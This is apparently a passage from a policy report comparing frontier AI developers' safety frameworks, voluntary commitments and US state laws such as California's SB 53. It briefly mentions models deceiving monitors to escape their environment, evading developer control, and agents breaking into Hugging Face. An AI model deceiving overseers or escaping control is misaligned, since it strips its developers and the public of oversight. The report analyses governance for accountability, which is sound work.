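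Because progress compounds, a fivefold speed-up yields far more than a doubling does. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, or ninefold combined. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times. By the same arithmetic, fitting five years into one would give an improvement of about 59,000 times. The developers also measure speed-ups against different baselines. OpenAI uses 2024, Anthropic uses the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI, and Google DeepMind uses "historical rates".

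The companies' thresholds also differ on cost. A model that could replace every researcher for four times their pay would cross Anthropic's threshold, but would probably not meet Google DeepMind's condition of approximately comparable cost. OpenAI has no cost condition, but it requires a "superhuman" research scientist, so it could argue that a model no better than its staff does not meet its threshold.

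An ordinary test score from one company would be even harder for another to use. Neither of the other two companies has published a threshold that corresponds to Astra's result on OpenAI's debugging test. Google DeepMind may use evidence of how much its own research has sped up as well as test scores. In February 2026, Anthropic's policy still had a lower threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) decided that month that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that ruling it out took judgments "more subjective than we would like".

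### Why aviation has a number

When certifying large airliners, American and European regulators expect each type of catastrophic failure to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can work towards this limit because they can measure how often parts fail. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, which is within the limit.

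OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including isolated training environments, monitoring and training the model to behave well, so that one layer may hold if another fails. To estimate the probability that this protection fails, OpenAI would need to know how often the layers fail together. Their failures are unlikely to be independent, because deceiving the monitor would help a model escape its environment. Human attackers make the estimate harder still, because they learn from failed attempts and share what works.

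Developers rely on judgment where an aircraft engineer would use a fixed limit. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis and says it aims to balance safety with innovation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, welcomes the new lower warning levels in the latest version but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

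### The case for a common standard

A common standard would make it easier to compare companies. Someone who learns that OpenAI has rated a model High for self-improvement can't tell whether Google DeepMind would place it at either of its own levels. But a shared label isn't enough. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to security levels devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Level 4 means roughly that a company could stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies. Google DeepMind says it has adopted the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures RAND lists. Two companies could therefore both claim level 4 while protecting their models quite differently, unless the standard also included a common way of testing their defences.

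A common limit would also allow auditors to conclude that the risk itself was too high. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review will not judge the outcomes. Anthropic would rather have outsiders assess a developer's arguments, and is working towards public reviews of its Risk Reports. Such reviews could expose bad reasoning without anyone having to set a numerical limit too early. However, a company can dismiss a critical review as a difference of opinion, which is harder to do when it has exceeded a fixed limit.

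The companies tend to emphasise competition. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that pausing training of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did so without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. It argues that common standards would spare careful companies this disadvantage. Under current protocols, a careless rival can give other companies a reason to relax their own safeguards. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to lower its requirements after a rival's release, and Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the update containing this provision. Google DeepMind can count weak safeguards on a rival's public model as a reason to think that releasing its own model would add little risk.

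A common minimum would remove this incentive only if it covered every serious competitor. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce it. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is adequate. It also wants governments to harmonise their rules, because otherwise countries could compete by demanding less of developers.

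### The case against

The strongest objection to a common standard is that nobody yet knows how to measure what it would have to limit. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI proposes perplexity, used alongside other tests, as a starting point for common limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 9 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely pieces.

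Perplexity is less objective than it looks, because the score depends on the text and on how the software divides it. If one company's software cuts the same text into twice as many pieces, the score falls to its square root, from 9 to 3 for example, even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them.

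The difficulty of measuring risk is a good argument against fixing a single risk limit now, but a weaker one against common tests. Companies could run the same evaluations under the same conditions and publish the results alongside those from their own tests, which would help show which measures predict real danger. Aircraft regulators also needed comparable failure data to set a useful failure limit.

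Even sensible rules may need to change, as some in Anthropic's first protocol did. It required comprehensive tests at least every three months. Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well, and extended the interval to six months. It also dropped a rule about how much computing power to use when drawing out a model's abilities, because specific methods can quickly become outdated. A company can make these changes in one board meeting, while a formal standard may take years to revise. However, companies don't always update their own protocols promptly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, sixteen months after the last version. A standard could also set the required outcome and let companies change their methods, roughly as aviation's one-in-a-billion figure does.

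The companies that understand frontier models best are also the ones a standard would restrain, and they could write rules that suit their own products or that only rich companies can afford. OpenAI's proposal to base limits on perplexity, a measure it already tracks internally, is a reason to take that concern seriously. Security at RAND's level 4 would be expensive for any start-up. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs, but a small company can still train a dangerous model. The European Code partly addresses the concern about companies writing their own rules, because independent experts led the drafting and more than a thousand people and organisations took part. However, the Code still lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

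## Voluntary safety commitments and their record

Two years before the European Code, governments were already asking AI developers for voluntary commitments about severe risks. In such a commitment, a company promises to have a safety protocol with certain features, where it says what it will do about a dangerous model.

A company that publishes a safety protocol and then ignores it has kept its commitment to publish but broken the promises in the protocol. It can also weaken the protocol without breaking the commitment, as long as the protocol keeps the features the company committed to include. Mistral committed to publishing a protocol but had not published a full one by June 2026, so it broke its commitment regardless of how carefully it handled its models.

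### What companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Amazon, Samsung, China's Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), consists of eight numbered promises about risk management, accountability and transparency.

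Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. A company could base these thresholds on a model's abilities, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model. It had to explain its choice and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

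In the strongest promise, signatories agreed to continue developing or deploying a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. "In the extreme", if no safeguards could achieve that, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government highlighted this promise in its press release. The text contains no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. However, each company sets its own thresholds and does its own assessment, so signing restricts a company that tolerates a lot of risk very little.

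The companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they were carrying out these commitments, but they could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company weighs its own commercial interest against the public's. The companies would still share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. Signatories must also explain how outsiders are involved in assessing their risks, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that none are.

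Signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish a safety framework. They reserved the right to change their approach to any of the eight promises as the science developed, as long as they explained the change publicly.

### Who met the Paris deadline

METR's early 2025 list of published protocols includes those of ten of the sixteen original signatories, counting xAI, which had posted only a draft. Mistral, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung's document covered only AI that runs on its devices.

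The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, also graded what the companies had written. It found that ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil at least one component of the commitment, among them Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, divides the same results into six companies that met the commitments in full, four that met them in part and six that fell short. Unlike the number of missing documents, the grades depend on the Midas Project's judgment of what counts as adequate.

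Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published as promised. Nvidia, one of the four that joined late, was the only addition to the early list by the time of METR's survey in December 2025. None of the six original signatories that missed the deadline had published a full protocol ten months later.

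The Chinese companies have a partial excuse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) points out that China already regulates advanced AI, so companies there rely less on governing themselves. But Zhipu AI signed the commitments anyway, and the excuse doesn't apply to Mistral or Inflection.

The effect of the Seoul promise is hard to judge, even among the companies that kept it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published protocols before the summit opened, though Google DeepMind did so only four days earlier. The summit could therefore have prompted at most seven of the ten companies to publish, and some of those might have published anyway. Still, several protocols appeared shortly before the deadline, which suggests that having a date helped.

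### xAI's draft and Google's late model card

xAI posted its draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and xAI said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline without a public explanation and published a final version in August.

xAI could argue that nothing in the Seoul text rules out a draft. However, signatories had agreed to publish a framework in order to demonstrate how they had achieved what they promised. A document that covers none of a company's existing models can't demonstrate much about how the company handles them.

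Google's dispute was about Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, which it released in March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. Google told critics that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks after the release. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company answered that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

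Google can reasonably argue that it kept to the wording of the Seoul commitments. Signatories committed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but set no deadline for each report. Critics have a stronger argument that the delay went against the commitments' purpose, because people were already using the model while Google called it experimental. If a company can postpone its safety report by calling a release experimental, outsiders can't rely on having the report when they need it.

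### The 2023 White House commitments

The companies had made similar promises to the US government a year before Seoul. Seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish reports on their models, research risks to society and work on major social problems.

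Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the 16 companies could show that they had kept the eight commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

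The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last, with four.

| What Wang and colleagues scored | Result |
|---|---|
| All 30 indicators, average company | 53% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74% |
| Ten other companies | 41% |
| Labelling of AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

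The highest and lowest scores in the table can be misleading. Many companies got full marks for labelling because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Eleven companies scored zero on the security of their weights, but some of them largely don't develop models, and others may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

The study measured what companies disclosed, not what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of their actions, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero. Scores could also be too high. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company was also doing something contradictory,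 because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test.

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through agreements that let a US government institute test their models. Companies tended to do best on promises that suited their business, so they may have done some of what they promised without any commitment. The study didn't measure what they would otherwise have done, so this remains uncertain.

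### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Anthropic is the most difficult case for anyone who wants to rely on voluntary promises, because it had made the most demanding one and received the Midas Project's best grade. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

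If a model in training became able to help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, the policy called for ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the weights. If Anthropic didn't have these ready, it would have to pause until it did, however much that hurt its business.

The pledge was never absolute. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, defended the new policy in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. But he concedes that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself to them.

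In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge and turned its strictest requirements into recommendations for the industry, which it said it "cannot commit" to following alone. It kept a promise to delay in certain competitive situations. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to find more weaknesses in its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme do. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments". It will publish its progress towards them and will try not to lower a goal just because it missed it.

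Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the announcement of the change, gives three main reasons for it:

- **Thresholds proved ambiguous.** Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer easily argue that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies ended.
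- **Governments did not step in.** Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it says, policymakers turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **The highest levels of safeguards may be impossible for one company.** RAND has said that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

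Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose. This is a fair point in its favour, because openly withdrawing a promise harms public understanding less than keeping it and quietly redefining its terms.

The old policy also appears to have changed what Anthropic's engineers worked on. The company says it developed better filters to comply with ASL-3, and it activated those safeguards in May 2025. This account is specific, though it comes from the company itself.

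The main objection is that Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it could serve its purpose. A promise to pause matters most when a developer has a lot to lose by pausing and rivals are close behind, and Anthropic could foresee both conditions in 2023. In the new policy, Anthropic admits that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic would say that it is more honest to change the policy early than to break it later. But outsiders who relied on the pledge now know that the company may withdraw its other promises when it expects them to become hard to keep.

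Another objection is that rivals may follow Anthropic's lead. Its argument works best if they would carry on at the same pace whatever it did, yet Anthropic also claims in its announcement that its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If other companies copied Anthropic when it made strict promises, they may also copy it when it relaxes them. Anthropic could reply that a rival gives up almost nothing by publishing a document but could lose its market position by pausing. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for weeks without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence about a halt with no end date, which the old pledge could have required.

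The change may also conflict with Anthropic's promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. The text has no exception for competition. But the signatories reserved the right to change their approaches to all eight promises if they explained why, and Anthropic explained the change at length, so on a literal reading it probably complied. If so, any signatory can withdraw even the strongest promise made at Seoul by publishing its reasons.

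Like Anthropic, other AI companies retreated from their safety commitments. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still ranked Anthropic first, partly for its transparency and relatively established safety framework, but gave it an overall grade of only C+.

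### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding".

The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work, and so will an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with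 tech CEOs* adds that the signatories acknowledged that governments might eventually turn these measures into law.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 at first, later 20, from several continents | Six, all American |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets and explains its own | None |
| Promise to stop | No development or deployment if risk can't be kept below the thresholds | None; companies promise to fix the problems they find |
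| Publication | A safety framework, and public information about how the company carries it out | No promise to publish a framework or audit results |
| Outside checks | Explain how outsiders are involved, if at all | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Board | Assign roles and responsibilities within the company | An independent board committee |
| Deadline | The Paris summit in February 2025 | None |

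All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, so the accord adds to their earlier promises. Its most useful addition is the requirement to have an external auditor, since the Seoul commitments allowed a company to explain that it had no outside assessors. The board committee could also matter. At OpenAI, for example, the board is the only formal check on the chief executive's decision to release a model.

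But the auditor will assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer intended its filter to block half of all dangerous requests and it did, an auditor could report that the control worked. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer would at least have to compare the remaining risk with a threshold that it had set and explained.

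Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They will meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Until those standards exist, two companies could pass audits that have little in common, and the public may not find out because the companies haven't promised to publish the results.

### What can hold a company to a voluntary promise

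Neither the Seoul commitments nor the accord contains a penalty. A company that breaks them could still face consequences through its reputation, contracts, investors or laws against deceptive statements.

Reputation is the most common explanation of what would make companies keep voluntary commitments, but it works only if somebody notices a breach and cares about it. The Midas Project's Jimmy Pham worried that companies would enjoy the reputational benefit of their promises without following through. A company gets that benefit when it signs, with a government helping to publicise the commitment, while any damage from a breach comes later, when a small non-profit publishes a table of grades. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done to fulfil a commitment six months after making it, which would at least make failures easier to spot.

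Contracts protect customers more firmly than public promises do. A public promise is usually not a contract, because the public gives nothing in return. But a bank or government department that buys access to a model could require the developer to follow its published protocol and give notice of any changes. If the developer broke the protocol, the customer could end the contract or claim damages. However, these clauses would protect the customer's own interests, so a bank might not object if the developer skipped testing whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

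Investors can insist on similar terms, replace directors or refuse further funding. They have reasons to do so if a disaster could destroy the company, but they also lose money when it pauses. Securities law also gives them a way to challenge what a company says. Anthropic has announced that it confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a step towards selling shares to the public. If the sale goes ahead, buyers will be able to sue over materially false statements in the final version, which could include claims about safety. American courts often dismiss suits over vague expressions of good intent, however.

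Laws against deception can make a voluntary promise enforceable without any statute on AI. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in American commerce. The commission must show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Many states have similar laws that their attorneys general can enforce.

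A privacy case shows how voluntary promises can become enforceable. No law had forced Facebook to promise its users control over their information, but in 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of making such promises and breaking them. Facebook settled without a fine and accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

A frontier developer would be exposed in the same way if it told customers that it tested every model for dangerous abilities before release and then released one untested. The claim is specific, and internal records would show whether it was true. A promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk would be much harder to use in a deception case, because the commission would first have to establish what it meant. Deception law also does little to stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise. Anthropic's customers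 would struggle to argue that version 3.0 misled them, since the company announced what it was changing and why. The legal risk also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, although outsiders can check only specific ones.

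## Laws that require developers to publish and follow a protocol

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to follow the safety protocols they publish, and the state's attorney general can sue those that don't. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require protocols from January 2028. The European Union also regulates many of these companies, but its officials receive the whole protocol, while the public may get only a summary.

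None of the three states sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be. The developer writes its own rules, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. If a company promises to have outsiders test every model before release, then skips the test for one model because the launch date is close, it has broken the law. A competitor that never promised outside testing can legally skip it for every model.

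California adopted this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened experts to advise on what should replace it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the vetoed bill would have required developers to put safety protections in place before they began training a model and to hire independent assessors every year. SB 53 requires neither and leaves much to the companies. Its opening findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledge that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

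### What SB 53 requires a protocol to describe

The full text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects. A large frontier developer must describe how it approaches:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into its protocol;
2. setting thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
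4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the protocol, and deciding when a changed model needs a new public report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that all this happens;
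10. managing the risks of its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

Much of this overlaps with METR's nine common elements, but the act omits some of the most demanding ones. A protocol can comply without giving any conditions under which the developer would halt a release or stop developing a model, and without explaining how the developer draws out a model's full ability in tests.

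Even on the ten subjects, a developer has a lot of freedom. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could deal with the fifth subject by stating that it uses no outside assessors, and would break the act only if it left the subject out.

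The act's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. The deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
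- evades the control of its developer or user.

An attack in which a hacker closely directs a model through each stage seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does, because a human oversees it. Harm that builds up over many small incidents seems to be outside it too. The act also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and drops in a company's share price. Many developers' protocols cover more than the definition does, but the act doesn't require this.

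### Reports on models, incidents and internal use

A protocol is a general document, so SB 53 also requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and each substantially modified version, due no later than release. Every frontier developer must publish one, whatever its revenue, but the basic report covers only the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took to follow the protocol. The last item is the most useful for checking whether a developer kept its promises, because readers can compare it with the protocol and look for missing steps.

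The deadline would have made Google's delay in publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro harder to defend. Under the act, the report is due by the time a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model is exempt. Google might have argued that an "experimental" release was a form of evaluation, but that is hard to argue about a product that the general public can use.

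Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
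- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only incidents in the fourth category can occur before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged. Legislators narrowed several of the categories in earlier drafts to incidents that cause actual harm. If a foreign intelligence agency stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody had died or been injured as a result. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so it would be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes. This is a serious gap in a law meant to give the government early warning.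 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The act exempts these summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports from California's public records law, so the public doesn't see them. An earlier draft would have made developers publish their assessments of internal models. Anthropic thinks the near-term risk of losing control is greatest inside AI companies, so the public has the least information about the setting that at least one developer worries about most. Legislators justified the exemption by saying that disclosing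 such documents could threaten public safety. That is plausible for a description of weak points in a company's monitoring, but less plausible for a general statement of how large the company thinks the risk is.

Employees may know about a breach long before the state does. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed.

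### Amendments, redactions and false statements

A developer must review its protocol at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define "material" or set any standard for the justification, so a developer could comply by writing that the old rule had become too expensive.

The 30 days start when the developer makes the change, and nothing in the law's text requires notice before a change takes effect. A company whose model fails a test in the protocol could therefore weaken the test, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this. The company would still have to publish its transparency report when it released the model, with a summary of the steps it took under the protocol, and a summary that concealed the change might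 well be misleading.

SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, which makes later investigation possible. However, the law doesn't assign anyone to compare the two versions, and a reader who suspects that a developer redacted an embarrassing test result as a trade secret can't check.

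The ban on false statements covers more than the protocol. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its protocol. The attorney general could therefore act on a misleading blog post or interview without having to show that the claim mattered to customers' decisions, which a federal deception case would require. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

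The penalty for a violation depends on its severity but can't exceed $1 million. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The text doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company that skipped a promised test on ten models might face one penalty or ten. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that fails to publish its transparency report has broken the act but doesn't appear to face a fine under it.

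### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Articles from the winter of 2025–26 often describe the original bill, which differed significantly from the final law.

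The original version of New York's law prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Because the law set this limit, not the developers, a company could have violated it while fully following its own protocol. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the prohibition, dropped an annual independent audit, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The amendment also replaced New York's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk with California's.

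The remaining prohibition would have been difficult to apply, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a risk is unreasonable. But courts decide similar questions about cars and medicines, and even an uncertain prohibition might make a company hesitate. New York, like California, can now penalise a developer for departing from its protocol but not for having a poor one.

The remaining differences between the New York and California laws mostly concern what the state learns and who oversees the law. New York requires a protocol to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this as one of several protections beyond California's. This requirement could help stop developers from dismissing a subject in one sentence, although they could still describe a weak precaution in detail.

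Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Under the January amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026), this period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. However, the amendment dropped the original law's protections for whistleblowers.

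Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York. It identifies the company, its offices and contacts, and its major owners. For a private company, a major owner is anyone with at least 5%. Operating without a current statement costs $1,000 a day. The developers will pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law.

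That office can write regulations, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to definitions. This could be the most important difference. The office may consider requiring developers to report and publish more, including what happened after an incident. If developers responded to the law with vague protocols, the office could try to require more without returning to the legislature. But its power is to implement the law and improve transparency, so it probably couldn't tell a company how much risk it may take.

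### Illinois, California and the auditors

Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53's design as "trust but verify", in which companies devise their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The law is weaker on verification than on trust, because California requires no audit and gives no agency the routine job of testing whether a developer followed its protocol. The Carnegie report itself recommends strengthening the state's system for evaluation and assessment.

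*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a protocol and undergo an annual audit start a year later.

Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate sent to the House, the developer hires an outside auditor that has experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. In a signed report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes and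 explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

Unlike the public, an auditor can read what a company has redacted. If the company has redacted a threshold as a security risk, for example, the auditor can check that the company applied it. The developer may insist that the auditor read the documents on its premises, take no notes and keep no copies. These restrictions protect against spies, for whom an auditor's laptop could be an easy target, but they also make it harder to assemble the evidence for a critical finding. The state receives only the redacted report.

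An Illinois auditor still checks only whether a developer followed its protocol, and would find no breach if the developer fully followed a weak one. The White House accord has a similar limitation, but Illinois also requires the findings to be published and penalizes violations, which the accord does not.

Auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Having only a handful of possible clients also makes it harder for an auditor to be strict, because losing one means losing a large part of its market.

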